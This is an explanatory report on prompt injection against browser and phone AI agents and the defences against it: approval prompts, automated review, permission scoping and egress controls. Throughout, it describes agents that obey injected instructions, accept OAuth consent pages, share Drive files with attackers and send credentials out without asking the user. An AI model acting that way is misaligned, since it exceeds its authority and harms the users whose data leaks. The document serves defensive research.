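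- On HarmonyOS, success fell from 97.50% to zero.
- On Android, it fell from 100% to 44.44%, since some agents could obtain the screen's contents by another route.
- On iOS, it stayed at 97.14%, because the protection responds to screen recording and mirroring but generally doesn't prevent individual screenshots.

Restricting access to the text version of the screen had no effect, either alone or in addition to blocking screenshots. Hiding data from the agent also prevents it from using that data when the user wants it to.

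### Assistants that come with the phone

The nine agents in MobiBound do not include the assistants that phone makers build into their own devices, which may have tighter limits. *From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) found that instructions displayed on the screen worked on all five agent frameworks it examined but consistently failed on phone makers' system-level agents. The paper suggests this may be because the phone makers' agents are integrated more cautiously with the phone.

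Android now has a separate framework for assistants that operate apps. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only a preinstalled assistant with a special permission can use it. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and the system asks the user to approve them. The assistant then operates the apps on a virtual display in the background. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says that Gemini can reach only the apps the user allows.

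In the refund example, limiting the session to the shopping app would stop the agent from opening the bank app, so it could not re-enter or share anything from there. The session would not give this protection if it also covered the bank app, perhaps because the user wanted to see whether the refund had arrived. Limiting the session to certain apps would not by itself prevent the agent from approving the shopping app's request to read contacts. Whether the agent could approve the request would depend on whether it could press the button in the permission dialog.

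Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a screen-automation permission that lets Gemini read and interact with other apps' screens. Users can make this access more permissive by choosing "Always allow".

### What the two tests leave out

SOPBench and MobiBound both find high rates of leakage, but they give the attacker different advantages.

| | SOPBench | MobiBound |
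|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Text on a page, or the whole page | An app the user has installed |
| Where the private data is when the attack starts | In the agent's history | In another app or the phone's shared data |
| What the agent must do | Write the data into the page | Find the data and transfer it, or grant access to it |
| Can the user's task continue without the leak? | Yes | No |

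In SOPBench, the agent leaks data already in its history, so clearing that history between tasks would remove the data before the attack began. Clearing it would not help against the MobiBound attacks, in which the agent collects the data during the task under attack. MobiBound therefore demonstrates a more demanding chain of actions, but its attacker first has to persuade someone to install an app and use it with an agent.

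Neither test reproduces the whole attack on the supplier's page, in which the agent would have to read the instruction on one site, fetch the contract from another and send it through a third. In both tests, the place that contained the instruction also received the data, so the agent did not need a third site or app. The tests also leave out leaks within a single site or app, such as from one email to another.

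Another limitation is that neither test includes Claude Opus 5 or its successors, which obeyed far fewer injected instructions than earlier models in Anthropic's tests. The results also don't show how often users encounter pages and apps with injected instructions, because the attack runs were designed so that every agent encountered one.

Neither study compared agents with people working without one, either. A malicious app could display the same demand directly to its user, and some users would comply, but the studies didn't measure how many would look up their bank balance and type it into a shopping app to find out about a refund.

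## When does asking the user first stop a leak?

When the malicious app in MobiBound requested access to contacts, the agent pressed "Allow" without consulting the user. A confirmation prompt requires the user to approve an action before the agent performs it. Most vendors rely on these prompts, but Zenity's attack on Claude for Chrome worked even in the mode that uses them.

### What makes an agent ask

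*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes when Google's browser agent stops for approval. The agent asks before opening sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as those for banking or personal medical information, and before signing in to a site through Google Password Manager. Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action, it "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user take the step.

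The site list is ordinary code, so an injected instruction can't make the browser skip it. Deciding whether a click is consequential takes judgement, and Chrome uses models for part of that work. Parker writes that Google is still improving its accuracy on unusual cases. If the model that has just obeyed an injected instruction also decides whether to ask the user, it can get that decision wrong too. A separate model that doesn't read the page is less exposed to this risk.

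Fixed triggers cover only what their designers listed. In the supplier example, the agent visits no bank and the user is already signed in everywhere, so neither the financial-site check nor the password check would apply. Unless the file store is on the list, the software would first ask the user when the agent tries to send the email, and only if it recognises that action as consequential.

OpenAI's current documentation for developers sorts actions by how much approval they need.

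| What the agent must do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand control to the user | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Ask immediately before acting | Sending a message; changing who can open a file; deleting data; making a payment |
| Proceed if the original request allowed it, otherwise ask | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading a file; accepting a browser's permission prompt; sending private data for a use the user specified |

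Under these rules, typing private data into a form already counts as sending it, and so does opening a web address that contains the data. An agent that followed the rules would have asked the user before sending the data out in both ShadowLeak and the Comet file theft.

OpenAI tells developers to enforce the rules in their own software as well as in their instructions to the model. This matters most when the model writes code to operate the computer, since one script can perform many actions and a user who approves the script approves all of them. Sample code in OpenAI's computer-use guide checks a click again right before making it, because the page may have changed since the approval.

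OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks before high-impact actions and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. For business customers, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, approval of a website can last for one turn (the work done in response to a single message) or for a whole conversation. Employees may also be able to save an "Always allow" choice. Longer approvals interrupt the user less often but cover actions the user hasn't yet seen.

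If the user chooses "Manually approve", Claude for Chrome asks before each action. The user can allow only that action, allow everything on that website, or refuse. Even after the user allows everything on a website, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation.

Anthropic's permissions guide is inconsistent about the "Skip all approvals" mode. It requires explicit permission for authorisations and sensitive information in every mode, but also states that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this one. Both can be true only if the user's original request counts as explicit permission.

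### When the agent gives the consent

A consent prompt protects the user only if the agent can't answer it. Chrome's approval request appears in the browser's own interface, outside the web page. Many other consent prompts appear on ordinary pages, where an agent can click "Accept" as easily as any other button.

The browser-security company SquareX demonstrated the problem on Comet in an October 2025 study. *3 Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* (Security Boulevard, 2025) gives the company's full account. The user asked Comet to research start-ups, write a summary and send it back through a document-sharing site. Comet searched for such a site and chose the first result, ShareDocs, an app owned by the researchers, who were playing the attacker.

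ShareDocs offered a "Sign in with Google" button, which led to Google's real consent page. This page is part of OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. ShareDocs asked for permission to read, write and send the user's Gmail, and to see and download every file in their Google Drive, and Comet accepted. The app then shared the document as promised, so the user received the summary and had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

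The consent page named the data and the app that would receive it. A person might have wondered why a document-sharing site needed to read their mail, but Comet treated the request as a step in the task and approved it. The attacker could then collect mail and files directly, including files that colleagues and customers had shared with the user, so Comet didn't have to copy any messages.

In another of SquareX's demonstrations, the user asked Comet to complete outstanding tasks from their inbox. One email asked for all company documents. Comet opened Google Drive and gave the attacker's account permission to edit every file, one after another. Drive warned in time that the recipient was outside the organisation, but only the agent read the warning.

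SquareX sells browser protection, and its account gives no success rate for either attack. The demonstrations still show that Comet could give consent on the user's behalf. In IT Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers*, Audrey Adeline of SquareX said that Comet's security had already improved a lot, but that agents were easy to convince that a harmful step was part of their task.

Under OpenAI's current rules, an agent must ask before changing sharing settings or granting persistent access. It may accept a browser's permission prompt or a third-party "are you sure?" warning without asking again if the user's first message explicitly allowed it. A developer has to decide which rule applies to a page like Google's. If the developer treats it as an ordinary browser prompt, the agent could approve access that lasts long after the task.

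An employer can't easily make this distinction from network traffic. SquareX's *Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* points out that Comet's requests and its user's requests come from the same browser and look alike. SquareX recommends labelling the agent's actions so that employers can apply stricter rules to them, such as blocking high-risk OAuth permissions for apps they haven't approved.

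According to IT Brew, Browserbase, which supplies browsers for AI agents, and the password manager 1Password let a person approve an agent's request for access to a particular site without giving the agent the password. The agent can still use the session once it is signed in, so the approval controls which accounts it can enter but not what it does there.

### What the prompt has to show

When an agent asks to share private data, OpenAI recommends that the prompt state what the data is, who will receive it and why. Adding where the data came from also helps, because an unexpected source can reveal that the agent has strayed from its task.

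Suppose the user in the supplier example has also asked the agent to email the supplier a question about delivery times. The agent obeys the injected instruction and prepares an email with the contract attached. A prompt reading "Send this email?" would look normal, since the user is expecting an email. The prompt "Send contract.pdf from your files to an address you have never used?" would look suspicious, because the user never mentioned a contract, the task gave the agent no reason to open the file store, and the supplier would probably have written from a known address. If the user had asked only for a summary of the page, even the vaguer prompt might raise suspicion, because that task involves no email.

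The recipient's address can be the only sign of a leak. When Claude Sonnet 5 emailed a sales report to an impostor in tests by Seip and colleagues, everything but the address matched the user's request, so a confirmation prompt would have helped only if it made the unfamiliar address noticeable. But an unfamiliar address is weak evidence by itself, since people often write to new contacts for good reasons.

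The mail program can fill in some of these details without relying on the model. It can read the attachment's name and the recipient's address from the message, then look for the address in earlier mail. It can't as easily identify the source of text the agent typed into the message, because the agent may have read it in another application several steps earlier. Software that tracks the origin of data, as SOPGuard does, could supply that information.

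*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files. In 31 of them, the user saw a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine, even though approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A prompt that asks "Send this email?" also leaves out the action's effect if the user has to open the draft to discover the attachment.

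Some systems let the user change an action as well as accept or refuse it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who may edit the details of an action before it goes ahead. In the supplier example, the user could remove the attachment and still send the question about delivery times.

### Whether people read the prompts

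Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The Singapore Consensus reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Users may be careless, or nearly all the commands may be safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the higher rejection rate suggests that they consider plans more carefully than individual commands.

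Anthropic also ran an experiment to distinguish inattentive approvals from justified ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

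Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review each action. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

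The study is limited evidence about leaks. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a person about to send their own contract might check more carefully. The prompts contained programming commands, which are harder to interpret than the name of a file and a recipient. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which is a poor basis for a defence that depends on people reading every prompt.

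Smaller studies suggest that supervision can help, though people may watch the wrong things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on pages containing dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Supervision made participants less likely to fall for the designs in 14 of 16 tasks. It also narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path, so they noticed less of the rest of the page. Many agents show their written plan beside the live screen, and participants had to divide their attention between the two.

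*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people can miss defects even when they actively supervise coding agents. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely. The study concerned faulty code rather than stolen data, but a user who carefully reads an incomplete confirmation prompt can miss a leak for a similar reason.

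### How often to ask

A confirmation prompt is most useful before an action that is rare and hard to reverse, such as sending a contract to a stranger. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time ran a task from start to finish and had the user inspect only the final result. By then the user can still correct a badly formatted report, but it is too late to stop a leak.

People also seem to welcome pauses that give them a real choice. *Morae* (2025) tested an agent that stops when it finds several reasonable options, such as two products that fit the request. All ten participants, who were blind or had low vision, preferred it to OpenAI's Operator and another agent, although it took longer. They were choosing what they wanted rather than looking for attacks, so the result supports well-placed pauses more than security prompts.

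If an agent asks about everything, the user has to stay nearby, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating a long task. People also get into the habit of approving the prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can become less safe when it asks more often, because every request uses some of the reviewer's attention.

The figures from Claude Code can illustrate this. Suppose one agent asks about every action, so a leak always produces a prompt, but by then the user has seen more than 50 and catches only 5% of dangerous requests. Another agent asks only about actions its software considers risky. It fails to ask about one leak in ten, but the user sees few prompts and catches 17%. The selective agent stops

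0.9 × 17% ≈ 15%

of leaks, about three times as many as the agent that always asks. The real rates for emails and file sharing may be quite different, and both results would be poor for a mailbox full of confidential material.

Users who tire of prompts often turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. Among the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically. All 290 were reports of things going wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm. The Singapore Consensus cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users interrupt agents more often even as they approve more actions automatically, so some are still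 supervising.

To reduce the number of prompts, OpenAI advises developers to let the agent finish all the safe work first, then ask just before the risky step. The agent may combine several clearly defined actions into one request, but should not include later steps that are still uncertain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests testing reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's output, then giving those who miss them a break or more training. An organisation could do this, but it would be hard to arrange for someone using a browser agent at home.

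### Letting software review the actions

Anthropic and OpenAI now replace many of the prompts with automated review. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI has a similar feature, but users must enable it in the settings before they can select it. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends starting with the mode in which the desktop app asks before using the internet or leaving its workspace.

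Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, compared the two systems in July 2026. It ran 72 injected-instruction scenarios ten times each, with goals that included stealing private data. OpenAI's automatic review reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The test therefore shows a clear benefit from OpenAI's review, but it could not have shown a large one from Anthropic's. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own extension.

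Automated review can also save the user's attention for unusual cases. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The user had to decide whether one specific report should go to a public site, rather than review another in a long series of routine commands.

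The classifier that acts as reviewer also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses, including attempts to steal data. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and one engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does so for work that affects other teams.

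For some transfers, the vendor or employer can remove the user's option to approve. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier should never allow certain actions, including sending code or passwords to an outside service. Users who want to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. OpenAI's business controls are stricter because an employee's approval cannot override an administrator's block on a website or on uploads to it.

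## How much does narrowing an agent's permissions help?

An administrator's block removes a permission instead of asking whether the agent may use it, so it works even if nobody reads a prompt. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) credits Saltzer and Schroeder with formalising the principle in 1975.

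The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. The developer of a calendar app knows in advance what the app will do, but a computer-use agent might summarise a web page and then file expenses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this flexibility tempts developers to give agents a broad set of tools and credentials from the start. Agents with broad access also tend to use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a narrower one would have been enough.

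A scoped permission can limit the sites an agent reaches, the operations it performs, the objects it can use and how long its access lasts. The table applies these limits to the supplier example, where the user wants only a summary of one page.

| Limit | What the summary requires | What the agent has |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The supplier's site | The supplier's site, the mail account and the file store |
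| Operations | Reading | Reading, filling in forms and sending mail |
| Objects | One page | Every message and every file |
| Duration | Until the summary is finished | As long as the user stays signed in |

### What mail and file services let an app request

Connectors usually get access through OAuth, the standard behind the consent page that Comet accepted for its user. An app requests one or more scopes, which each specify a type of data and what the app may do with it. Google advises choosing the narrowest scope possible, but developers can choose only from the scopes a service offers. The table shows the Google and Microsoft scopes that most closely match five simple tasks, excluding Google's special scopes for Gmail add-ons.

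| Task | Google's closest scope | Microsoft's closest scope |
|---|---|---|
| See who has written, without the text | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic |
| Read one message | gmail.readonly, which covers the whole mailbox | Mail.Read, which covers the whole mailbox |
| Draft a reply for the user to send | gmail.compose, which also allows sending | Mail.ReadWrite, which also allows reading and deleting mail, but not sending |
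| Send one message | gmail.send, which allows any number | Mail.Send, which allows any number |
| Read one file | drive.file, which also allows editing and deleting it | Files.Read, which covers all the user's files |

Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email, but Google doesn't. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* documents a connector between Outlook and AI assistants that requests Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, so the user has to send each draft in Outlook. An injected instruction could still make the agent address a draft to a stranger, but the data would leave only if the user sent the draft without noticing. With Google's gmail.compose permission, the agent could send the draft itself.

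Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity. It classes gmail.readonly as "restricted", its strictest category, and gmail.send as "sensitive", which is less strict. This makes sense for an app that only sends mail, since the app can't read the mailbox. But an agent that can read a file store needs only gmail.send to pass the files to an outsider.

Google offers two imperfect scopes for an app that needs a single file. drive.readonly lets the app see and download every file in the user's Drive. drive.file limits it to files the user uses with that app, but also lets it edit and delete them. Neither scope is narrower in every respect, so least privilege alone doesn't settle which to use. drive.file protects the contract better, because the agent can't send a file it can't open. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies how far scopes can be ranked by narrowness, using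 Google's published tables for 517 programming interfaces.

Microsoft has scopes for individual files, but they are hard to use for narrowing an agent's permissions. Files.Read.Selected gives an app access for several hours to files the user selects. It works only with work or school accounts and only for Office 365 file handlers, not for apps that call Microsoft's general programming interface. Files.SelectedOperations.Selected requires an administrator's consent.

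Access can outlast the task as well. Microsoft's offline_access scope lets an app keep using data when the user is away, and Microsoft's login library requests it by default. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that permissions should last for the current task instead of a whole session. In their system, a model proposes short-lived permissions, and a program with fixed rules checks them before any action takes effect. When a permission expires, the agent can't read anything new, but what it has already read may remain in its context.

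Even a short-lived scope permits a type of operation, such as sending mail, rather than only the specific message the user wants to send. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, which uses the wording of the task to determine which specific operations to permit. The paper reports that PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call in tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, and on a separate OpenClaw installation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that the wording of a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may request more access than the user intended.

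### Keeping accounts out of the agent's browser

OAuth scopes restrict apps that connect to a service through its programming interface. A browser agent working in the user's session doesn't use that interface, so it can do whatever the website lets the user do. The simplest way to narrow its access is to run it in a browser that isn't logged in to the user's accounts.

With logged-out browsing, an agent that tries to open the file store reaches only a login page. OpenAI's cloud browser worked this way until August 2026, when the company added sign-in. Logged-out browsing doesn't protect data that the agent gets by other means, such as the chat history or a connected mail account. The agent may still be able to type that data into a public form.

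A separate browser profile keeps its own cookies, so the user can sign the agent in to some accounts and not others. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) recommends keeping email, source code and the control panels of cloud services out of agents' profiles. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, but the advice doesn't depend on Akto's product. Following it would fully protect the mailbox and the contract in the supplier example. However, a profile stays the same from task to task, so once the user signs in to mail to let the agent answer a message, the agent can also use that account when it next summarises a stranger's page.

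Vendors also block whole categories of site. Borah writes that Anthropic blocks financial, adult and cryptocurrency sites in Claude for Chrome, although Anthropic's current guidance is that Claude asks before opening financial sites. Neither rule covers email or file-storage services. Borah also describes the blocks as guardrails the model follows, not limits it cannot cross. In one test Borah mentions, the agent got approval for a plan listing the sites it would visit, then visited one that wasn't listed, even though no attacker was involved.

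### Chrome's origin sets

Google's design for Chrome chooses the sites separately for each task and has the browser enforce the choice. Parker described the design in December 2025, and it works as follows:

1. The planner, the Gemini model that reads web pages, proposes the next action.
2. If the action involves a new origin, a gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. The function never sees untrusted page content, so an injected instruction can't address it directly.
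3. Chrome assigns each relevant origin to one of two sets. The agent can take in content from a "read-only" origin. On a "read-writable" origin, it can also click and type.
4. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including frames embedded in a page the agent is allowed to read.
5. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page.
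6. If the critic rejects an action, it returns feedback so that the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The origin sets limit where data can come from and go to, even if an injected instruction has taken over the planner. The critic can reject a harmful action on a permitted site, but it relies on a model's judgement. It also has less information than the planner, which may already be following the attacker's instructions when it proposes the action. Chrome adds confirmation prompts and a check on web addresses that the model generates.

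In the supplier example, producing the summary requires read access to one origin and write access to none. Multiplying sources by destinations, as in the original count of six routes, gives 1 × 0 = 0. Even if the agent tried to follow the injected instruction, it could neither read the contract nor write it to any site.

Google's first release was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set. Under that release, the supplier's site would be both readable and writable, which leaves one route, from the supplier's page back to itself. The contract can't move along that route because the agent still can't access the file store, but the agent could type something from its chat with the user into the supplier's contact form.

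The missing read-only set matters more when a task involves several sites. Suppose the user asks the agent to compare the supplier's prices with the contract and email the result to a colleague. The agent has to read the supplier's site and the file store, and read and write in the mail account. With a read-only set, data can move from three sources to one destination, which makes three routes. If Chrome makes all three sites writable, there are nine routes.

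Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). Around that time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests found that Gemini could read frames from other origins, but the tests don't show whether the gating function had approved those frames or didn't apply to them. In August, Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) again described the critic and the limit to relevant origins but did not mention separate sets for reading and writing. So there is no public confirmation that Google has released the read-only set. Neither of Google's accounts gives an attack success rate with and without these protections.

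Berschadski adds that in Chrome's business version, an agent can't access or export data that its user isn't authorised to access or export. However, a single task usually requires far fewer permissions than the user has.

### ceLLMate: rules for each website

An origin set can't let an agent comment on a website while preventing it from changing the account's password there. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls Chrome's two levels of access coarse and proposes rules for individual actions.

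ceLLMate enforces such rules by checking HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website's server. Rules about clicks are unreliable because the same point on the screen can be a "read" button on one page and a "delete" button on another. Agents can also find another route to a page. When the researchers stopped a test agent from opening a particular site directly, it reached the site through a search engine. Pressing the "Place order" button produces the same kind of request however the agent gets to it.

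Each website's developers supply an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The developers, an employer or another trusted party then writes policies that allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition. A policy that permits orders below $50 may also need to limit the number of orders, since otherwise the agent could place two for $49 each.

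Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and selects the websites and the smallest set of policies that the task requires. The model is given no web pages. The user reviews the selection, which then stays fixed until the user changes it. A Chrome extension checks every request against the selected policies and blocks actions on unrelated sites.

Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the right policies for 207 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and GPT-5.1 for 201. When the models were wrong, they sometimes granted unnecessary permissions and sometimes left out necessary ones. Filling in details such as a spending limit was harder. On the 32 shopping tasks that required such details, the models got both the policies and the details right 81% to 97% of the time.

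The researchers tested ceLLMate's enforcement with 12 scripts that directly attacked GitLab, a site for storing code, as though an attacker already controlled the agent. The test therefore didn't depend on a model obeying an injected instruction. The attacks included stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding an outsider as a collaborator. The user's task required only reading and writing issue reports, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Checking the requests made a series of page visits 7.25% to 15% slower.

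This is strong evidence that the enforcement works when the rules are right, but it covers only one website and two simple user tasks. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks an agent could complete across the web with ceLLMate running. They built the 51-entry GitLab sitemap by hand, and other sites would need their own. If a sitemap leaves out an action, only the browser's and the model's existing protections apply to it. ceLLMate also doesn't yet check WebSockets, connections that many sites use for live updates.

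*AC4A* (2026) also applies detailed permissions to browser agents. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading or creating, and the same permissions apply to agents that call a service's API.

### Progent: rules that a model writes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies least privilege to agents that call tools. Its rules cover both the tool and the details of a call, so a policy can allow Slack messages to Alice and forbid them to anyone else. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

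A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content. The policy may have to change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Her email asks it to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new permission.

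Progent handles this with a solver, a program that checks whether a new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it, unless the developer has set Progent to accept or refuse all such changes. The model that writes the policies may be misled by what it reads, but it can't expand the agent's permissions unnoticed.

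The main tests used GPT-4o and accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. The first policy, which was based on the user's request, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any later changes, so it provided most of the protection. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so this person would have had far fewer decisions to make than someone approving every action.

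Progent also helped models that were already more resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. These models are now old, and a model that rarely follows injected instructions would benefit less in absolute terms.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct policies and because a malicious tool result might lead the model to relax them. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone refuses the bad expansions. In tests with attacks aimed at the update step, again with every expansion accepted, successful attacks increased only marginally.

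For computer-use agents, the larger problem is that Progent doesn't cover clicks in a graphical interface. It could restrict what an agent does through a mail connector, but not what the agent does when it opens the same mailbox on screen.

| | Chrome | ceLLMate | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | A gating function chooses the origins | Developers or another trusted party write policies, and a model selects from them | A model writes the policy, and people can add fixed rules |
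| When? | When the agent proposes a new origin | Before the task | Before the task, with changes as it proceeds |
| What does the software check? | The origin, and in the full design whether the agent may act there | Each HTTP request | Each tool call and its details |
| Effect on attacks | No published figure | Blocked 12 of 12 scripted attacks | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo |
| Effect on usefulness | No published figure | Page visits 7.25% to 15% slower; no test of task completion | Task completion about the same |

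### When the task itself needs the dangerous permissions

Some tasks require private data, untrusted content and a way to send something out. If the user asks the agent to check a supplier's page and answer a customer's email, it has to read both sites and send mail. Even a perfect policy leaves two routes for data, and the one from mail to mail can leak private messages. Narrowing permissions doesn't prevent that leak, but it reduces what an attacker can take by protecting the contract in the file store.

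Limits based on origins are especially weak for email. Searching a mailbox or opening a message on screen usually takes a click, so the agent needs write access to the mail site even if the user only wants to know what a message says. That access also lets it send mail to anyone. ceLLMate could allow reading and block sending, since they produce different requests, but only if the mail service or another trusted party has described those requests.

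A model that infers permissions from the user's request can also get them wrong. In one of ceLLMate's tests, a model confused adding a sofa to a wish list with adding it to a shopping cart. A policy that is too broad can still let injected instructions move data, while one that is too narrow interrupts the task and may lead the user to grant wider access. ceLLMate grants no access when a request is too vague, such as one to buy a coffee maker without naming a shop. This is safe but inconvenient, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks stopped.

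No policy of this type stops an attacker from misusing an action that the task requires. An agent that ceLLMate allows to comment on GitLab issues could post private information there, because ceLLMate doesn't check what the comments contain. Shi and colleagues left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests because the attacks steered the agent towards a different hotel, a choice that the task permitted. In tests by Seip and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 emailed the sales report to an impostor. A rule naming the right recipient would have stopped this, but the address would have to come from somewhere the attacker couldn't change.

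## Can controls on outgoing traffic stop a leak?

A rule that fixes the recipient of an email still works after the agent has read private data. Egress controls extend this idea to the rest of an agent's traffic, using rules outside the model to limit where the agent may send data. In the supplier example, the agent could open the contract and obey the injected instruction, but the software around it would block the contract from reaching the attacker.

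Controls on outgoing traffic can work even when the instruction looks legitimate. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

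### How data gets out

An agent can send data out by opening a web address that contains the data, submitting a form, sending a message or changing who can open a file. The table shows what three kinds of control can examine in each case. A network filter allows or blocks connections to particular servers. An address check reads the full web address before the agent opens it.

| How the contract leaves | Network filter | Address check | Rule in the mail service or file store |
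|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens a web address containing its text | The attacker's server | The full address, including the text | Nothing |
| The agent types its text into the supplier's contact form | The supplier's domain | The form's address, usually without the text | Nothing |
| The agent emails it to a stranger | The mail service's domain | An address at the mail service | The recipient and the attachment |
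| The agent shares the file with a stranger | The file store's domain | An address at the file store | The file and the person gaining access |

Content scanners search outgoing data for passwords, account numbers or other private material. They can cover the first three cases if they run where they can read the data before it is encrypted. They can't find the contract in the fourth, because the file never leaves the store through the agent's connection.

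A control also has to be where the data leaves, which in ShadowLeak was OpenAI's computers, not the employer's network. Similarly, PromptArmor warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram may automatically contact a website to preview a link. The app makes that request, so a filter around the agent never handles it.

### Allow-lists and network sandboxes

A destination allow-list lets an agent contact only the servers on the list. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking outgoing requests by default, permitting only trusted destinations, and blocking internal addresses unless the agent clearly needs them. An attacker might otherwise be able to use an agent on a company's server to reach administrative pages that are closed to outsiders.

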